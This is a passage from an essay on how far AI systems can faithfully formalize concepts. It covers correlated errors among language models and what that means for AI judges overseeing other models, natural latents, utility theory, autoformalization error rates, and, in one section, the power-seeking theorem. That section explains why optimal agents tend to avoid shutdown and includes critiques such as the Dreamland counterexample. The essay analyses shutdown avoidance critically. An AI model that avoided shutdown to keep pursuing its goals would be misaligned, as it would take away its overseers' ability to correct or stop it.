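Meir Friedenberg and Halpern independently developed a similar idea at the same time, according to Gonczarowski and Moses. They tied each person's beliefs to the moment when that person acts. The mathematics is closely related, but in a game where two players' computers automatically confirm each other's emails until one is lost, Friedenberg and Halpern's condition can hold, while Gonczarowski and Moses's cannot. Friedenberg and Halpern were also working on a different problem, which was how to describe people carrying out a shared plan. Although the two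 teams worked separately, Halpern and Moses had written the original paper on the timing problem together.

### What the agreement is evidence for

Two facts make common knowledge a case of convergence, and they support different conclusions. The first is that researchers proved the standard definitions equivalent when information forms partitions. In that setting, a theorem proved with one definition holds for the others, and people don't have to argue about which one to adopt. The equivalence would hold even if one person had written all the definitions.

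Several people arrived at the idea of common knowledge with at least some independence and for different purposes. Lewis wanted to explain conventions, while Aumann wanted to know when people with different information can disagree. They needed much the same structure, which suggests that it wasn't an artefact of either problem. This evidence would be stronger if historians could establish what Schiffer and Aumann had read.

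Neither fact protects against a mistake that everyone makes. The standard definitions all assume that people can tell exactly which states they have ruled out and that they draw every conclusion that follows. The early ones also left out time. The agreement among these definitions did not reveal that common knowledge might be impossible between two people looking at the same boat. Agreement between AI systems calls for caution too, since they may share even more of their assumptions.

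Halpern and Moses exposed the problem with time, but they did not work independently of Aumann. They noticed the problem because they were applying his concept to computers, where every message takes time to arrive and some never do.

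## Whether agreement between AI systems is independent evidence

How strongly agreement between AI systems supports an answer depends on how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, suggests relying on such agreement because nobody can verify most philosophical answers. It says that "if they were getting at the truth, one should expect them to converge", but several systems could also propose the same definition of agency because they had learned the same mistake.

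The post also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman that doesn't rely on agreement alone:

1. Train several very capable AI systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. One system might give more weight to intuitions about cases, and another to simple principles.
2. Test them on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
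3. Put uncheckable questions to the systems with the best records, and trust their answers.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that people could combine the answers of several of the best systems, in the hope that what they have in common is close to the truth. He acknowledges that this could fail because the rules that work best on checkable questions may not be the best for philosophy, or because the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to philosophical questions, which would be another reason for doubt. And systems that follow different rules may still have learned from the same texts.

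### How much a second system adds

Suppose an AI system proposes a particular definition with probability 0.8 if the definition is right and 0.2 if it isn't. One system's proposal then favours the definition by 4 to 1. If a second system answers independently and proposes it too, the ratio becomes 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 to 1.

Now suppose that 60% of the time both systems take their answer from a common source, such as an article they both learned from, and so give the same answer. If the definition is right, the chance that both systems propose it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.736. The table gives the results for different amounts of sharing.

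| How often the answers have a common source | Chance that both propose the definition if it is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| 60% of the time | 0.736 | 0.136 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Always | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |

Adding more systems barely helps if they may share a source. If ten independent systems all proposed the definition, the evidence would favour it by more than a million to one. With a 60% chance that all ten used the common source, the ratio would be about 4.4 to 1. This is lower than for two systems, because ten matching answers are so unlikely without a common source that they are mostly evidence of one.

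Nobody knows the real probabilities for a definition of agency. But in this example, the share of answers that come from a common source equals the correlation between the two systems' errors. Researchers have measured such correlations on questions with accepted answers.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models, most questions had nine wrong options, and the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling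 for shared companies and architectures.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some official answers may also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question on which all four models gave the same answer, but it differed from the answer key. The paper also used a stricter test that accounted for each model's tendency to favour certain options. Two of three Claude models still shared more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than chance would explain, though the test used only 46 questions.

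Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will often agree even if they are independent. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. So if one AI system approves another's definition, it may be partly because both miss the same flaws.

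If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Across three datasets, the figure for the models was between 2.2 and 2.5. People's errors were also correlated, but less so, and the corresponding figures for them were between 4.0 and 5.8.

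In Kohli's experiment, agreement between models was evidence that their answer was right, but weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would have been. A typical model matched the human majority 68% of the time, and when all nine models agreed, they matched it 91% of the time. Nine independent judges, each 68% accurate, would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

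The newest measurements, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two responses with 91% to 93% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, close to the 60% in the example above. The three were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't help. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was less accurate than that of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

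This is a problem for Shulman's plan, because choosing the systems with the best records may mean choosing those whose remaining errors are most alike. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. The checkable questions in Shulman's second step could partly correct for the problem by revealing shared mistakes among systems with different rules of reasoning, though the mistakes those systems share about philosophy might be different.

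A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If only one AI system came up with a good new definition of deception, a vote would also reject it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives more support to using consensus among different models to choose answers to reasoning problems, but it finds that combining models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

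In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether Lean translations of mathematical statements were faithful to the originals. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, or 98.7%. Zhang and colleagues say this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models' errors are correlated.

### Agreement on open-ended questions

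Someone who defines a concept has to produce an answer, not choose one from a list as in a multiple-choice test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with identical responses scoring 100%. Responses from different models averaged between 71% and 82%. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time called it a river.

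In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 80% similarity, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of repetition. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed that threshold two or three times as often, so this baseline similarity doesn't account for the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the study had no human responses for comparison. Wenger and Kenett made that comparison on creative tasks and, as quoted by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses resemble each other much more than people's do.

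Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses still mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Human writers also have a favourite metaphor for time, which would have appeared many times in the models' training data. Philosophers have similarly written many times that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. If five AI systems proposed this definition, their agreement would mostly be evidence of what philosophers have written.

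### When agreement reflects the world

AI systems might also agree because they have learned about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared models of images with models of text and found that larger models were more alike in which items they represented as similar. Huh and colleagues think models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Shared text can't easily explain why a model trained on photographs resembles one trained on writing, though people's choices about what to photograph and write about might.

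Later work has narrowed this claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of images and texts, measured the similarity that remained by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are each other's nearest neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models also agree to some extent about which set of links connects all the items with the shortest total length, but agree much less about the distances between items.

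Agreement about which cases are similar would not be enough to define a concept. Two systems could both represent the moth's camouflage as closer to a lie than to a misread timetable, yet differ on which cases count as deception. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that models can have similar internal structures without those structures representing reality.

### Natural latents

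John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Their main theorem needs three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and they divide the world into those parts in the same way.
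- Mediation: each agent's latent explains the whole connection between the parts. Once the agent knows the latent's value, one part gives no more information about the other.
- Redundancy: one can work out the first agent's latent from either part alone.

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. If the first agent's latent is natural, the second agent's latent determines its value, whatever latent the second agent uses. This is because the two parts are independent once the value of the second agent's latent is fixed. Each part alone gives the value of the first agent's latent, so the two results always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so the first agent's latent has just one possible value once the second agent's latent is fixed.

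If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they carry the same information. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee, because the second agent could use one of the parts itself as its latent, and the first agent's latent must then be recoverable from that part.

Temperature, which Carnap used as an example of explication, is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable piece of gas in a closed container at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature. Given the temperature, the details of one piece provide almost no information about those of a distant one.

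The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches usually give the same answer, so knowing the second answer leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first on average, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair toss. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first answer.

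Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but don't prove, that efficient systems will often use them when they do. But if someone showed that a proposed concept met the conditions for a natural latent, we would have a reason to expect other agents to be able to express it, even if few AI systems had proposed it.

Convergence would not make the concept faithful to the original one. For example, two long batches of a person's statements would each reveal roughly how often the person says something false, and the batches might be nearly independent given that rate. The rate would then be an approximate natural latent, and AI systems might well converge on it. But it counts honest mistakes as well as lies, so using it to define deception would define a different concept.

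### Training AI systems on different texts

Modern models are all closely related because they learned directly or indirectly from the web, as Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Training models only on texts from before a concept existed would make AI systems more independent, as well as making rediscovery tests fairer. Levine and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. Telling a modern model to ignore later ideas isn't enough, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

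Talkie's training texts predate the work of Friedell, Lewis and Aumann on common knowledge, so researchers could test it on the concept by describing the muddy children puzzle and asking what the father's announcement adds. Levine and colleagues consider a similar test for science, quoting Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

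So far talkie's abilities are modest. When the researchers showed such models some computer programs and asked for new ones, the correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, asked to reverse a function that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, did so by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Some later knowledge also got into talkie, including facts about the United Nations, which didn't exist until 1945. The researchers used Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which reintroduced some modern influence. Even with a clean cutoff, talkie would share background with Lewis and Aumann, who grew up with much of the literature it was trained on.

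Models trained on separate literatures would have less in common. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. If that model and talkie reached the same definition, shared text would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need to check what each model was trained on, since the cutoff date is only a rough guide. The Chinese model predicted later histories less well for events starting some years before 1840, because the court chronicles in its training data end in 1820.

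*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports an early attempt at rediscovery with a model trained only on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model sometimes produced phrases close to the idea that the Earth moves, but no coherent argument for it. It had only 110 million parameters, so its failure is weak evidence of what a larger model could do.

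Researchers can also disguise familiar material so that a model can't rely on memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation, using three episodes from the history of science and two constructed ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time when they were replaced, where guessing would give 50%. It still recognized relativity every time, because the formula gave it away. Its accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the constructed episodes, which it could not have remembered from history books, so the names seem to have carried meaning that the model needed. Removing such meaning would be a serious problem in testing a definition of deception, since a system can't judge whether the definition fits the concept without knowing which concept it is.

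## What theorems show about a definition

An AI system that proposes a definition of value or power can also prove theorems about it, probably many of them. Theorems have helped people's definitions catch on, as Aumann's agreement theorem did for common knowledge. But a proof starts from the definition, so it can't show by itself that the definition matches the concept it is meant to capture. How much a theorem adds to the case for a definition depends on what the theorem states.

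- A *representation theorem* starts from conditions that the concept ought to meet and proves that only one kind of object meets them. Anyone who accepts the conditions then has a reason to accept the object. People still have to judge whether the conditions are right, but they can usually do this one condition at a time.
- An *impossibility theorem* proves that nothing meets every condition on a list. It can rule out a whole class of definitions, including ones that nobody has proposed yet, but it doesn't support any particular definition.
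- Many other theorems state *consequences* of a definition that someone has already adopted. These are the weakest evidence of faithfulness, because unfaithful definitions have consequences too. From the crude definition of deception, for instance, one can prove that nobody can deceive a person whose beliefs are always true. That holds of real deception as well, but the definition still counts the misread timetable.

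A consequence of a definition can count against it if the consequence is clearly false of the concept the definition is meant to capture. A surprising consequence can count in the definition's favour if people then find independently that it holds of that concept.

### Utility as a formalization of value

The best-known representation theorem about value is the one that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. There are four axioms:

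- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a 30% chance of L to a 30% chance of M when the other 70% yields the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

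According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of *u*, weighted by probability.

The proof shows how to build *u*. Suppose an agent would rather spend a week in the mountains than at the beach, and rather at the beach than at home.

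1. Let *u* be 0 for home and 1 for the mountains.
2. By continuity, some chance of the mountains, with home otherwise, is exactly as good as the beach. If that chance is 70%, let *u* be 0.7 for the beach.
3. By independence, replacing the beach with that 70% chance makes no lottery better or worse. So a coin toss between the beach and the mountains is as good as an 85% chance of the mountains, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.
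4. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the mountains, and the agent prefers whichever chance is higher. That chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, which one can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The numbers 10, 17 and 20 describe the same preferences as 0, 0.7 and 1, because the beach is still 70% of the way from home to the mountains. The fact that 20 is twice 10 therefore doesn't mean that the mountains are twice as good as home. The theorem also gives no meaning to the sum of two people's utilities, because nothing relates one person's unit to the other's.

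This uniqueness also holds only among functions whose expected value the agent maximizes. If we square the original numbers to get 0, 0.49 and 1, an agent that maximizes the expected *square root* of the new numbers makes all the same choices. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether 0.7 or 0.49 is the better measure of how much the agent values the beach. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue more generally that representation theorems neither explain what utilities and degrees of belief are nor justify maximizing expected utility. Some of these theorems also derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences, but Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that nothing in the theorems indicates that these probabilities are the agent's real degrees of belief.

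Von Neumann and Morgenstern were open about this. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes it legitimate to calculate expectations.

### What utility leaves out

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values, most of which never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The review traces this habit to economics, where the theory of revealed preference treats people's choices as showing what they prefer. Developers rely on the same idea when they have people choose between a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind people chose.

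Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this leaves out much of what people value. They object, among other things, to the completeness axiom. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would make them prefer it, and it doesn't. No single utility function can represent this, because it must give the two options either unequal values, which means the person prefers one, or equal values, which means a small bonus would decide the choice.

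Some philosophers reply that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose an agent to losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and cannot compare B with either. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it began. Johan Gustafsson uses this kind of argument to defend completeness. Elliott Thornley answers that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would refuse A− after giving up A. Researchers still dispute whether an agent following this rule will end up behaving like a utility maximizer anyway.

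Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preference is a *thin* concept. It only ranks options, whereas thick concepts such as honesty and helpfulness both describe a thing and evaluate it. Two patients may prefer the same doctor, one because she is honest and the other because she is gentle. A utility function could assign the same numbers for both, but the patients would disagree about a new doctor who was honest and brusque. To predict what people would endorse in new situations, one needs to know their reasons.

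Without further restrictions, some utility function also fits almost any behavior. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, their purchases maximize a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. An "agent" that never acts is a perfect maximizer of a similar function. So we can predict very little about what an AI system will do from knowing only that it maximizes some utility function.

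A defender of utility can reply that outcomes can be described in as much detail as needed. If honesty matters, the description of each outcome can include how honest everyone was, and *u* can weigh honesty against the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this reply falls short. It still assumes that people can always trade one value off against another, and whoever describes the outcomes still has to do the hard work. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, they have to work out what the other person was trying to achieve.

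Another reply is that utility was never meant to be a complete account of value. The economists Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, hold that theories of how people actually decide are meant to provide predictions and understanding, so one would judge a representation theorem by whether it helps with those. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took a similar view in a passage quoted in *Valence need not be bounded; utility need not synthesize*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They compared utility to force and mass, which begin as mere definitions but come under "empirical control" through the theories built on them. Utility has done well by that standard. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximize it "wildly successful" in economics and other fields.

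The theorem is good evidence that utility captures consistent preference between gambles, but poor evidence that it captures value, because the axioms are only about preferences. Still, the theorem made the disagreement more precise. Someone who thinks that freedom and security are incommensurable can name completeness as the axiom they reject, whereas an informal definition of value would probably have left that assumption unstated.

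### An impossibility theorem about values

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that, without further assumptions, we cannot define a person's values as whatever best explains their behaviour. Suppose someone takes an apple instead of an orange. They may like apples more and have chosen well, or they may like oranges more and always choose what they like least. Both explanations fit everything the person will ever do. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't reliably give us the sensible one.

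Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This excludes the perverse explanation and still allows for mistakes. Someone else might prefer a different assumption, but they would still need to add one.

Evidence of this type is just as strong when an AI system proposes the definition. If the system defined value purely in terms of behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would apply however it had arrived at that definition. But the argument would count equally against a bad definition and a slightly less bad one, so it can't show which of the remaining candidates is faithful.

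### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers worry that very capable AI systems would seek power whatever their goals were, because power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, finished version 2021). They modelled an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

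They took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is one of the standard views in philosophy. The power of a state *s* is then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has and cannot affect, and the fraction keeps the result finite.

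A machine can either let its operators shut it down, which leaves it in state A forever, or go into a room from which it can reach B or C and stay there. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

Now suppose the machine's reward depends only on the state it ends up in. The rewards for A, B and C all come from the same distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest. Entering the room, which leads to B or C, is therefore the best action two times in three.

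The result doesn't need random numbers. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and four of these put the largest reward on B or C. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states.

The general theorem concerns two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possibilities after the first action include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after the second, as {B, C} includes a copy of {A}, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the second. This is because swapping the rewards of A and B turns every assignment that made A best into one that makes B best, so A can't be best in more assignments than B.

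Shutdown usually leaves an agent in one state permanently, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The original result guaranteed only that this holds for at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised that minimum to three-quarters for one of the original example environments. It adds that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

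### Objections to the power-seeking theorem

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had proved results only for optimal policies in finite environments, though they expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also noted that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

Turner later came to think the gap between optimal policies and trained systems was much more serious. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward works during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash may build habits of recognizing trash and moving towards it, without giving the robot the aim of getting reward. An optimal policy for the reward function could then be a poor guide to what the robot does. In later online comments, Turner conceded to an early critic that thinking about optimal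 policies had been misguided, and said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the work. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan using their own utility function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorem is about the wrong concept. People fear that AI systems will take control away from humanity, but an agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit people or save the whales.

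Thorstad also doubts that reassigning rewards tells us much about any particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of reassignments that favour a crime, but barely makes him more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system trained to care about people might be unlikely to have the reassigned goals that the theorem counts.

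His most interesting objection is a counterexample he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it only counts sheep. With ten such states in place of A, the machine could end up in 12 places. The highest reward is in Dreamland 10 times out of 12, so most reward functions now favour giving up control. If real systems would choose Dreamland, there is an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a bad guide to what an agent will choose, and that problem applies to the original theorem too.

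Dreamland counts against the theorem just as the misread timetable counts against the crude definition of deception. Whether an agent gains power by avoiding shutdown shouldn't depend on how many states someone uses to represent shutdown.

### Definitions chosen for their theorems

These examples suggest a general criticism, that researchers choose formalizations because they can prove things about them. Completeness allows a single number to measure each outcome, and Turner at the time defended using optimal policies partly on the grounds that they are easier to theorize about than realistic ones. If researchers keep only the definitions that yield theorems, published definitions will have theorems whether or not they are faithful to the concept.

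Selecting definitions because they yield elegant theorems can even make a faithful definition less likely to be chosen. Suppose there are 100 candidate definitions of power, of which 10 are faithful, and that 2 of the faithful ones and 40 of the others yield an elegant theorem. A researcher who insists on elegance is then choosing from 42 definitions, of which fewer than 5% are faithful, compared with 10% of the original 100.

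An AI system could make this selection much stronger, because it could try thousands of definitions and present only the one with the best theorems. Rewarding proofs isn't always a mistake. When Aggarwal and colleagues did it, their system found more statements about a Betti number, a concept whose value mathematicians had already established. But nobody has established the value of a formal definition of power.

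Theorists usually defend idealizations as starting points that people can handle. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Turner similarly defended his theorem as a simplified problem to solve before asking which differences from the real world matter. His critic replied that some simplifications describe a different thing altogether, and that an optimal policy for a realistic environment would be more like a complete answer sheet than a skill.

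To tell a useful idealization from a merely convenient one, one can weaken the assumption that made the proof possible and see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, when physicists added terms to the ideal gas law for the size and attraction of molecules, its predictions changed gradually and temperature remained a variable in the law. One can also change details that are irrelevant to the target concept, which should not affect the conclusion.

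Utility passes this test fairly well as an account of preference. Without completeness, a set of utility functions can replace the single one, and the agent prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. In the choice between countries, a function that gives more weight to freedom would rank them differently from one that gives more weight to security, so the agent has no preference. Common knowledge also did well, since Gonczarowski and Moses proved a version of the agreement theorem without requiring simultaneity.

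Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the machine acts optimally and found that the power-seeking tendency remained for many other ways of making decisions. In the example with three states, a machine that always picks the *worst* outcome also ends up in B or C for four of the six assignments. The broader finding makes the result more robust but casts doubt on the name "power-seeking", because a machine that picked one of the three outcomes at random would enter the room two times in three without seeking anything.

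Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replaced arbitrary goals with goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They proved that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner rejects the assumption that it learns one of them, citing a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes headed for that corner and sometimes for the cheese. Most goals consistent with its training give no reason to expect either behaviour, because they could favour anything in an unfamiliar maze.

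Dreamland changes a detail that should be irrelevant, and this can reverse the theorem's conclusion. The theorem therefore fails that part of the test unless someone can justify counting shutdown as one state and the alternatives as many.

An AI system could run much of this test on its own definitions by trying to prove each theorem again from weaker assumptions. People could also have it record every definition it discards, or could choose the theorems they want before it starts looking for a definition. These precautions would help show that a theorem was not an artefact of the search, but they would not make the definition faithful. For example, the theorem that nobody can deceive a person whose beliefs are always true holds under almost any change to the model of S and T, but the crude definition behind it still counts an honest mistake about a train as deception.

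## How often machine-written formal statements say something else

A proof checker can only use definitions written in a formal language. Autoformalization is the use of a machine to translate ordinary language into a formal one. Researchers have measured how often the translation changes the meaning, mostly on textbook mathematics, where people can compare it with a fairly exact original.

The extreme value theorem shows how small a damaging change can be. In words, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points, like the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions for a continuous function f on a set K:

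1. If K is compact and not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
2. If K is compact, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
3. If K is compact and not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Only the first is faithful. The second is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which f could attain a maximum. The third is true but trivial, since x can be y. Lean accepts all three as well formed. As with the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, failing to prove the second might expose the mistake, but the third has a valid proof. The version in words also leaves out the condition that K is not empty, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a translator can go wrong by following the words too closely.

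### Error rates on textbook mathematics

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of machine translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. This figure is rough because they describe the translating system only as state of the art and report agreement between judges only for a different set of 384 translations. Two experts labelled that set independently (kappa 0.81).

They also built a tool that tests what a translation implies and what implies it, then compares the results with what one would expect from the original. The tool caught 89.6% of deliberately altered statements, compared with 41.2% for checking whether a statement could be proved. Each method wrongly flagged about 3% of faithful statements.

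One change the tool missed was in the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. That is, a structure-preserving map between groups that sends only the identity to the identity never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and the theorem is false for monoids. For example, the map that sends each pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh nevertheless treat the change as a difference of convention that doesn't affect what one can prove.

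Zhang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from four university textbooks. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well formed. Two language models graded these for faithfulness, and three people reviewed the 67 that the models rejected. A majority judged 54 of them unfaithful, which is 27% of the 198 translations. The true figure is probably a little higher, because an expert found 3 unfaithful translations in a sample of 70 that both models had accepted.

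One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation matched this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. The three reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

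The reviewers often disagreed about other translations too. On 69 rejected translations, most of them from this agent, pairs of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time, with kappas from 0.12 to 0.27. They agreed 76% to 91% of the time on a random sample of another system's translations. Lean also showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Lean accepted about 95% of their translations. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these as unfaithful, but two other AI systems reviewed those 54 and found real errors in only 4. This means at least about 1% of the translations Lean accepted were wrong. The rate could be higher, because the reviewers did not check the translations GPT-5.2 had approved. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the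 reviewers, and both it and GPT-6 Astra may have seen the textbooks in training.

### Translating whole theories

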